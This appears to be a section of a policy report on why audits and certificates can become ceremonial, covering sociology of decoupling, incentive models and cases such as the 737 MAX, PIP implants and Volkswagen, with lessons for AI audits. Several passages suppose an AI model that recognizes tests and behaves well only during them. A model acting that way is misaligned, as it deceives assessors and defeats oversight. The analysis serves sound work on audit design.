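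## How a certificate comes to say little about safety

A fixed checklist gives reviewers less of the discretion that film censors and the FCC abused, but it makes passing without being safe easier.

### The chain from harm to sanction

Certification has several steps, and any of them can fail while the others work. Somebody identifies a harm and writes a standard meant to prevent it. A company gathers evidence that it meets the standard, and an assessor judges the evidence and issues a certificate. If the company later breaks the rules, an authority is supposed to impose a sanction.

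A government that wants to stop a coding model from helping users break into computer networks might set a standard that requires a written misuse policy, annual staff training, and a test in which the model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests. An assessor can confirm in an afternoon that the policy exists and that the staff attended the training. Skilled testers might need weeks to find out whether a determined attacker could get past the refusals. People who write standards therefore tend to favor requirements that are easy to document.

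Even under a good standard, the evidence can mislead because the developer usually produces it. A developer can train the model on the test questions, submit a version with stricter filters than customers get, or limit what the assessor sees. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, point out that developers control much of what an assessor would need, including training data, test procedures and terms of access. An audit may cover only the data and measures that the developer and assessor have negotiated.

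Assessors often depend on the companies they assess for money. If companies choose and pay their own assessors, an assessor that fails many clients will lose them to a more lenient competitor, even without bribery. Reputation gives assessors some reason to be strict, since a certificate from a firm that passes everyone ought to be worth less to its clients. But buyers can't punish leniency they don't know about, and they often don't find out until a certified product causes harm.

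Certificates also go out of date. Suppose a buyer is 95% confident that a newly certified model is safe, and each update has a 3% chance of making a safe model unsafe. If no update makes an unsafe model safe, the buyer's confidence should fall to about 79% after six updates and 70% after ten. A developer that updates its model every two weeks would make ten updates in under five months, while many certificates are valid for years.

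A company faces no consequences for breaking the standard unless somebody acts on the violation. An authority may lack staff, or it may hesitate to withdraw a certificate because thousands of customers depend on the product and doing so would expose its own mistake. Public Citizen says the White House budget office did not answer the group's first two letters of complaint about Grok.

These weaknesses compound. If the standard, the evidence, the assessor, the certificate and the sanction each work 80% of the time, and they fail independently, all five work together only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the failures are probably connected, since a company that chooses its assessor can often shape the evidence too.

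### Why ceremony survives without fraud

Sociologists have explanations for this that work even if everyone means well. The most influential comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that many organizations have elaborate rules, departments and plans that have little to do with their daily work because society regards such structures as proper and rational. An organization that adopts them gains support and money whether or not its work improves. Meyer and Rowan called the underlying beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effects.

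One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which an organization needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic analysis a company commissions to reassure investors. Perhaps nobody reads or believes it, but if the company's plan fails, managers can cite it to show they were prudent. An AI company's safety framework could serve both purposes.

Close self-inspection would create a public record of an organization's failures, so organizations keep their formal structure separate from their work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, avoid data on results and state goals vaguely. Meyer and Rowan give the example that "hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Outsiders, including accrediting agencies and governments, cooperate because accepting a credential at face value is easier than inspecting what lies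 behind it.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also helps predict which certificates will become ceremonial. They placed organizations on a continuum according to how easily outsiders can evaluate their output. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to prove that a school has produced a defective graduate. In AI safety, an assessor can check whether a model's attack on a test network works, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the model is safe in general. A general certificate of safety is therefore more likely to become ceremonial than a report on one dangerous ability.

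This explains why organizations adopt procedures of doubtful value, but not why auditing keeps spreading despite decades of criticism. The accounting scholar Michael Power has worked on that puzzle since the 1990s, when he described an "audit society" in which auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. He argued that auditors increasingly examined an organization's control systems instead of its work. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), Power looks for an explanation in the audit trail, the record that lets someone later trace what an organization did. On this account, producing the trail also shapes the dispositions of the people who produce it. An engineer who has filled in test logs for years, for instance, may come to feel that a complete log is what makes a release safe.

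Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how companies' procedures can change the standard they are meant to meet. The American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices that showed attention to the law, which is often called symbolic compliance. Some of these measures worked, but many did little. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated.

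*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a follow-up study, used the same data to find out who won. The odds of even a partial victory for the employee were about two-thirds lower for each procedure that a judge relied on without examining it, and about 70% lower for each one that a judge had examined and found adequate. An unexamined procedure therefore helped an employer almost as much as one found adequate. By 1999 judges were relying on unexamined procedures in more than 35% of district court opinions, compared with between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s.

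The data cannot show whether the procedures persuaded the judges or whether the judges cited them to justify decisions they had already made. Krieger and colleagues doubt that the citations were mainly a pretext, because the association was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. The finding matters for AI law because if a statute requires "reasonable" safeguards, and judges or officials come to accept whatever documents the large developers already produce, those developers will in effect have set the standard.

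A company could fix some of these problems, but not all, by doing what its own documents require. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization does not follow its own rules, from means–ends decoupling, in which it follows them but does not achieve their purpose. They consider means–ends decoupling the more common and consequential form today, as organizations face growing pressure to follow their stated policies.

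If a developer never runs the tests in its safety framework, an inspector can discover this gap between policy and practice by reading the logs. But if the developer runs every test on a model that recognizes tests and behaves well during them, the inspector will find nothing wrong in the logs. More inspection may then make matters worse. Bromley and Powell argue that when organizations monitor activities whose effects are unclear, their internal structures become more complex, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from their main goals.

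This can happen without anyone planning it. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without central coordination, decoupling could be deliberate or could emerge unplanned.

### When paperwork is the cheaper choice

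A company that knows exactly what it is doing can end up in the same place for financial reasons. Suppose paperwork alone costs $1 million, real mitigation costs $10 million including its paperwork, and the penalty for being caught without mitigation is $50 million. Suppose also that mitigation removes any risk of the penalty and that the company cares only about money. If p is the chance of detection and punishment, paperwork alone is cheaper as long as:

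1 + 50p < 10

This holds while p is below 9/50, or 18%.

A penalty requires an auditor to notice the missing mitigation and a regulator to act on the finding. If the auditor notices half the time and the regulator acts on one such finding in three, the chance of a penalty is only about 17%, just below the 18% needed. At a 5% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $180 million before mitigation was cheaper than paperwork. Large penalties also have less effect on companies that can't pay them. A startup that can lose at most $20 million will find paperwork cheaper unless the chance of a penalty is above 45%.

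The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and employees' consciences, all of which favor mitigation. It also treats mitigation as all or nothing, though a company can usually do some of it. Burnat and Davidson's model of "proxy compliance" allows for partial mitigation. In the model, a vendor chooses how easy its AI system will be to audit and how far to reduce the chance of harm. Its customer sees both choices and decides how closely to monitor the system. Easier auditing and closer monitoring both raise the chance that evidence will exist if something goes wrong, and the vendor's expected penalty depends on that chance and on the chance of harm.

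The vendor makes its system only as auditable as the customer requires, because extra openness costs money and exposes the vendor to penalties. The vendor also reduces harm only as far as the threat of a penalty makes worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call this result proxy compliance, meaning that a vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

The problem is worse when customers cannot easily switch vendors. Customers who can neither leave nor credibly threaten to have little use for evidence of a fault, so they monitor less, and the vendor has less reason to reduce harm. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm without mitigation is 60%. A vendor with locked-in customers and no independent auditor reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero.

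The figures are illustrative, and the zero reflects the model's simple formulas more than anything a real audit could achieve. Burnat and Davidson also warn that independent audits can themselves become proxy compliance, in which case they add little. But the model improves on the simple calculation because the vendor does somewhat more mitigation each time detection becomes more likely. In the simple calculation, the choice is all-or-nothing, and the company still prefers paperwork when the chance of detection rises from 5% to 15%.

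### What a certificate adds to a buyer's knowledge

A certificate is informative only if unsafe products have trouble getting one. Suppose 80% of products are safe and 95% of the safe ones pass. If f is the share of unsafe products that pass, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a certified product is safe:

P(safe | pass) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × f)

The table applies this to 1,000 products under a weak test and a strict one.

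| | Weak test (f = 90%) | Strict test (f = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products certified | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe products certified | 180 | 40 |
| Chance that a certified product is safe | 81% | 95% |
| Chance that a rejected product is safe | 67% | 20% |

In this industry, 80% of products are safe, so a buyer could be 80% confident in a product without any certificate. The weak certificate raises that confidence only to 81%, which makes it almost worthless. Two-thirds of the products that the weak test rejects are safe, so most of the companies it penalizes have done nothing wrong. Even if the test passed every safe product, a certificate would raise the buyer's confidence only to 82%, so nearly all the improvement has to come from catching more unsafe products.

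Outsiders usually see only the pass rate, and they cannot work out f from that alone. The weak test passes 94% of products, but the strict test would also pass 94% in an industry where 99% of products are safe. A high pass rate therefore does not prove theater. To estimate f, somebody has to find out which products were unsafe, for example from later accidents or independent retests.

A weak certificate can be worse than none if buyers trust it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 products are unsafe, and a large buyer's own tests would catch half of those. If the buyer tested every product, it would let through 100 unsafe ones. If it stopped testing and relied on weak certificates, it would let through 180.

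### The defense of formal procedure

Paperwork can do some good even when a company adopts it mainly for show. A company that has to record each test may start running tests it would have skipped, and staff may keep running them out of habit. Meyer and Rowan similarly wrote that people who publicly support an organization's procedures also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". They took no position on whether ceremonial organizations serve society badly overall, but allowed that the good faith such organizations encourage might make them more effective in the long run. Power's account of the audit trail is a reason for caution, since staff may get into the habit of keeping records rather than looking for danger.

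Even a misuse policy that engineers ignored can help show in court after an accident that the company knew about the risk. Burnat and Davidson's model supports this argument, because a higher auditability requirement makes violations easier to prove and so leads the vendor to do more mitigation. With the numbers from their example and a customer who does no monitoring, the chance of harm would fall by about 18 percentage points if the required auditability were 0.2, and by about 33 points if it were 0.4.

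Records can also protect a company that did wrong, as the employment cases show. Krieger and colleagues describe employers that used formal personnel policies after the fact to justify discriminatory decisions. A record helps a court only if the judge asks whether the company followed the procedure and whether the procedure worked.

Requirements may help most by strengthening the position of safety staff inside a company. A safety manager who wants to delay a release will win the argument more easily if the law requires a signature. Meyer and Rowan observed that departments gain internal power by doing well on ceremonial measures, so even an empty requirement could help build a team that later does useful work. But the team needs authority. Krieger and colleagues cite studies of employers that set up compliance offices without giving them real power to change anything. They also cite evidence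 that procedures work when they contain tangible goals for which the organization is accountable.

### Telling theater from a slow start

Defenders of a new certification system can reasonably ask for time, because a system that will eventually work may look just like theater in its first year, with many new policies and few changes to products. If the system is merely slow, the share of unsafe products that pass should later fall as assessors gain experience, whereas under theater it will stay high however many documents the companies produce.

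A regulator could observe this directly by submitting products with known faults, without warning the assessors, and repeating the exercise a year or two later. For AI, it might submit a model it had secretly trained to help with some kinds of hacking. Ten such products in each round would be enough to detect a fall in f from 90% to 20%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70% would require about 60 in each round, so a few passes in the second round would not prove that nothing had improved.

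Planted faults test whether assessors can find problems, but not whether anyone acts on them. Signs of action include postponed releases, repairs after failed assessments, and withdrawn certificates. If certification works, harm should also eventually fall. Careful companies may be the first to seek certification, so comparing certified products with uncertified ones can mislead. It is better to compare the same companies before and after certification. The number of reported incidents is a poor early sign either way, because a working system will often uncover more problems in its first years.

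## What audits achieved in aviation, medical devices, cars, factories and workplaces

Since 2010, investigators have examined how certificates came to cover breast implants filled with industrial silicone, diesel cars that broke emissions limits, an airliner model that crashed twice, and a factory where more than 250 people died in a fire. Their findings are detailed enough to identify which part of each certification failed, but they don't measure how often certification fails, because correct certificates don't prompt inquiries. Field experiments in India and California are better evidence of whether audits reduce harm, because the researchers could compare similar sites under different rules.

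### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, together killing 346 people. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS to the MAX because its larger engines made the plane less stable in certain conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave MCAS false readings of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and it did this repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

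Boeing employees had done much of the certification work. American law lets the FAA delegate this work to a manufacturer's staff, who stay on the company's payroll but act for the agency. The practice is more than 50 years old and makes sense because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The FAA was supposed to keep new or safety-critical features for itself. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91, or 87%, by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

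The committee's records show how important facts about MCAS failed to reach the reviewers:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
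- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 another such employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the plane's tail surface further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

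The FAA also failed to share what it knew among its own staff. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes to MCAS, but the certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training did not.

Part of this was fraud. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. But much of the failure happened within the rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator test. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The case is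 therefore a good example of means–ends decoupling.

The FAA's supervision of the delegated work had a similar weakness. In an earlier audit, the inspector general had found that the agency's inspectors often reported minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than problems that could cause the loss of a critical system. Inspectors could correctly report a missing signature without learning anything about MCAS.

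The sanctions were weak too. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations against Boeing for $12 million, and Boeing agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it did not improve. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits over roughly the period of the violations. In February 2021, after the crashes, the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalties. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing paid another $1.2 million to settle two cases, both of which included allegations that it had unduly pressured employees acting for the FAA.

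In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, and increased the fines for pressuring employees who act for the agency. The FAA had already taken back one delegated task in 2019, the final check of each new MAX before delivery, and it did the same for Boeing's 787 in 2022. This check covers the airworthiness of each plane, not the approval of its design, which is where the MCAS failure occurred.

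From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did the final checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA concluded that both groups were reaching similar findings and returned the whole task to Boeing (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Alternating was a sensible way to test whether the company's inspectors were more lenient, although Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and both groups could have missed the same defects. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

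The FAA also found a stronger sanction than fines. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to producing 38 MAXs a month, and it has raised the limit only gradually, to 47 by the summer of 2026. Boeing earns its money by delivering planes, so it has more reason to fear such a limit than a fine of a few million dollars.

On October 20, 2026, the FAA certified the largest version of the plane, the MAX 10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Congress set these requirements in 2022, when it exempted the last two MAX versions from a rule requiring a modern cockpit alert system. In return, airlines must retrofit the MAX planes they already fly with safety improvements, including an additional source of the sensor reading that wrongly triggered MCAS. But the inspector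 general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One is to update the rule for reviewing new versions of old aircraft, which allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as a variant of a 1967 design.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe and beyond. EU law put implants in the highest risk class, so PIP needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier that a member state has authorized. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts.

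TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's design file and its quality system (its procedures for controlling production). Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited PIP eight times. They never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand.

PIP committed the fraud, but the audits did little to prevent it. An auditor who compares a company's procedures with a standard will approve any company whose written procedures are good. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland, argued that the invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Laboratory tests on a few implants from stock might also have exposed the fraud. The standard was adequate, since it required medical silicone, but the assessor looked at the wrong evidence.

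Courts have disagreed about whether the certifier is liable to patients. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts rejected similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Schmitt lost in the regional court at Frankenthal, which found that the certifier had not breached its duty of care, and lost again on appeal. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what that duty was, according to CMS (2017).

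Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, summarize the EU court's ruling of February 16, 2017 as confirming that a notified body's role is to protect device users, but leaving national courts to decide whether those users can sue it. The court also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

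That rule had a weakness, since a certifier that did not look was unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look harder. Germany's highest court dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later, although in 2020 it accepted in a different PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable. In France, higher courts overturned the Toulon judgment and then revived the case, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. That was more than ten years after the fraud came to light, so the threat of liability can have done little to make the original audits stricter.

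Legislators dealt with the problem more directly. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the case heavily influenced the revision of the EU's medical device rules. Under the new regulation, a notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples from production. Five years is a long interval, but because the visits are unannounced, manufacturers cannot clear their warehouses beforehand.

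### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen cheated on an emissions test that measured the right thing. American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit because it damages the lungs. To certify a model, the manufacturer runs it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. On the road, some Volkswagen diesels emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

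Volkswagen's software recognized an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. A car tested on rollers follows the test's speed schedule almost exactly while its steering wheel hardly moves, which rarely happens in traffic. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on, and the rest of the time it made them less effective. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the software was in four-cylinder diesels from the model years 2009 to 2015. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Volkswagen Used 'Defeat Device' To Skirt Emissions Rules, EPA Says* (2015) put the number of these cars in the United States at more than 480,000.

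Researchers outside the certification system found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to use them as an example for Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The BMW's results showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel could meet the limit on the road.

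California's regulators then began their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but emissions were still too high afterward. The company admitted what it had done only in September 2015, more than a year into the investigation, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels for sale without an explanation.

In this case the sanctions worked. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in the United States, more than a thousand times what Boeing had paid the FAA the year before. The EPA also told manufacturers in writing that it would add checks for such software and no longer rely only on laboratory tests, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015). Officials declined to describe the new checks in advance.

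Car manufacturers know the limit for a pollutant and how regulators measure it, so they can't complain that the standard is arbitrary. Regulators keep the time and road of the next measurement secret, so manufacturers can't program a car to recognize it.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

On September 11, 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety, but the building had barred windows and just one open exit.

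Social Accountability International wrote the standard, and a related agency accredited the certifiers. One certifier, the Italian firm RINA, issued the factory's certificate on August 20. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights network, RINA had used a subcontractor for the audit. Each organization could rely on the one below it, so only the subcontractor's staff needed to see the exits.

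RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited but had apparently stopped meeting it by the time of the fire. Factory conditions can change quickly, for example when a manager locks a door, but some of the problems were older. The Clean Clothes Campaign reports that workers had never had a safety drill and that only 268 of an estimated 1,500 workers were registered. One man who had worked there for five years said that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came. The campaign is not a neutral source, since its evidence comes largely from survivors and it has brought a complaint against RINA.

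If the registration figures are right, even a small random check would almost certainly have found a problem. An auditor who picked five workers from the factory floor would have had about a 1 in 5,500 chance of finding all five in the register (0.18⁵).

Auditors in a second set of audits had also missed the danger, or had not got it fixed for long. In a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, a company that bought from the factory said an independent firm had audited the site four times, until "no fire safety findings were left". The last audit was in December 2011. Repeated audits can make a building safer, but its managers can also learn from them what auditors look for.

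In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire as part of an extortion plot. But according to a computer simulation that the Clean Clothes Campaign cites, so many people could not get out in time because of the factory building's safety defects.

RINA, the certifier, has faced little penalty. Survivors and their allies filed a complaint with an Italian government office in 2018, and months of mediation produced an agreement that would have paid the families and required RINA to improve its audits. RINA refused to sign it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The standard, the evidence, the assessor and the sanction all failed, and this is the closest of the four cases to pure compliance theater.

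### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, much as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 473 factories to either the usual system or a reformed one that changed the auditors' incentives.

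| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
| Payment | By the factory, at a negotiated price | From a common pool, at a fixed fee |
| Repeat checks | None built into the audit | Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from chimneys, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. If every factory they reported was a real violator, about 88% of violators (52 of every 59) got a false pass. A clean report added almost nothing to a buyer's knowledge. A factory picked at random had a 41% chance of being within the limit, and one with a clean report had a 44% chance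 (41 of 93).

Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the difference came from their incentives. They already knew how to measure chimney emissions correctly, and more training would not have solved the problem.

The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. This result matters most because honest reports would be of little use if nobody acted on them. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, but it tended to reserve such penalties for extreme violations, which would explain why the worst polluters responded most. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a general rule in 2015.

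The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part of the design should therefore not expect the same result. Random assignment might do little if auditors expected nobody to check their work, and repeat checks might do little if a factory could still dismiss an auditor for reporting honestly.

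### Random inspections in California

Workplace inspections usually follow accidents or complaints, which makes their effect hard to measure. Inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, and injuries often fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. California's safety agency avoided this problem in some high-hazard industries by choosing workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

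Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the comparison group and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The second figure is probably less precise, because a few severe injuries can account for much of the cost. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business. A large cost to employers would probably have appeared in at least one of these measures, though inspections may still have cost them something.

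Fewer recorded injuries could also mean that employers had become better at hiding them. The study used compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. The fall also extended to larger claims, which one would not expect if employers were mainly discouraging workers from reporting minor injuries.

The same researchers later studied a federal program aimed at workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy. Some of these inspections were also random. Each one prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of about 9%. This was almost the same proportional effect as in the previous program, which had different inspectors and workplaces.

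In each of these inspections, a government inspector arrived without warning, looked at the machinery, and could impose a fine and order repairs, but did not issue a certificate. The results are therefore good evidence for inspection with consequences, but they provide little evidence about private certification, where the client knows the date and the auditor cannot punish anyone.

### Which auditors find violations

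Much of what is known about private auditors comes from the factories that supply international brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Audits found fewer violations if:

- a member of the team had audited the same supplier before;
- the auditors had less experience or training;
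- all of the auditors were men;
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

The researchers could count only the violations that auditors reported, and they did not assign auditors at random. Returning auditors may find less because the factory has fixed the problems they reported before. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also have better working conditions. The effect of training is harder to attribute to factory conditions, unless firms send their best-trained auditors to the worst factories.

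Other evidence makes the finding about payment more convincing. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them. Human Rights Watch collected examples of auditors being asked to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or in separate emails. A buyer who read only the report would have seen fewer problems than the auditor found.

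The finding about repeat visits suggests that audit firms should rotate their staff. The drawback is that newcomers take time to learn how a complicated product works, and Boeing's defenders could fairly say that its own engineers understood the 737 best. But Boeing did not lack that knowledge. At least one employee who acted for the FAA had identified the danger of relying on a single sensor years before the crashes, and the warning stayed inside the company.

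### What carries over to AI

The findings about incentives should apply to AI with little change. An assessor whom a developer chooses and pays is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat under the old system. If a developer's own safety staff certified its models on a government's behalf, they could face the pressure that Boeing's employees reported.

Measurement is a harder problem for AI models. Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two engineers measuring the same chimney should get about the same number, and everyone agreed that the number represented harm. Two assessors of an AI model's general safety may disagree because they used different prompts, without either being wrong. Repeat checks would work better for narrow abilities, such as whether a model can break into a test network.

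Serious AI accidents are also too rare, so far, for a study like the one in California. If inspections cut injuries by 9%, researchers comparing two groups of equal size would need about 1,850 injuries in the uninspected group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that injuries happen independently. Workplaces produce that many injuries, but researchers studying AI could not wait for that many catastrophic cyberattacks. They would have to count something more common, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and hope that disasters become rarer as those do.

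The certified products were also more stable than AI models. A Volkswagen that polluted in 2014 had much the same engine and software as when it left the factory, so engineers could still test it years later. Boeing changed MCAS once during certification, and that left important reviewers with an outdated idea of the system. Every update to an AI model can leave its reviewers similarly out of date.

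Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize a test, whereas an AI model can learn to recognize one without anyone intending it. Investigators could question the engineers and eventually get a confession. They could also test cars reliably outside the laboratory, because a car on a public road is in real use even with measuring equipment in the trunk.

A plane crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and investigators traced the first 737 MAX accident to a faulty sensor within weeks. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn whether the hackers used an AI model, or which one. Unless developers keep usage logs and investigators can obtain them, people may not discover that an AI model wrongly passed an audit, even after the model has done harm.

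## What audits and certificates for AI have shown so far

Compulsory audits of commercial AI began in July 2023, when New York City started enforcing a law on hiring software. The other main schemes are voluntary, newer or not yet fully in force. Nobody has shown that any of them reduced harm, and for several it is too early to expect such evidence.

| Scheme | Subject of the check | Assessor | Published | Consequence of failure |
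|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Selection rates by sex and race | Auditor whom the employer picks and pays | Summary of the results | None for a biased result; up to $1,500 a day per violation for a missing audit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | Private certifier whom the company pays | Usually just the certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| White House commitments of 2023 | Eight promises | None | Whatever the company discloses | None |
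| California's SB 53 | The developer's own safety framework | The developer, at its own expense | The framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, data, records, human oversight | Usually the provider, sometimes a certifier it pays | Entry in an EU database for most stand-alone systems | Fines or removal from the market, from December 2027 at the earliest |
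| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer's risk assessment and safeguards | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Mostly summaries | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to screen applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

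The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

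The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply, though it might be breaking other laws. Legislators expected publicity to push employers toward fairer tools, because applicants could avoid employers whose tools were biased.

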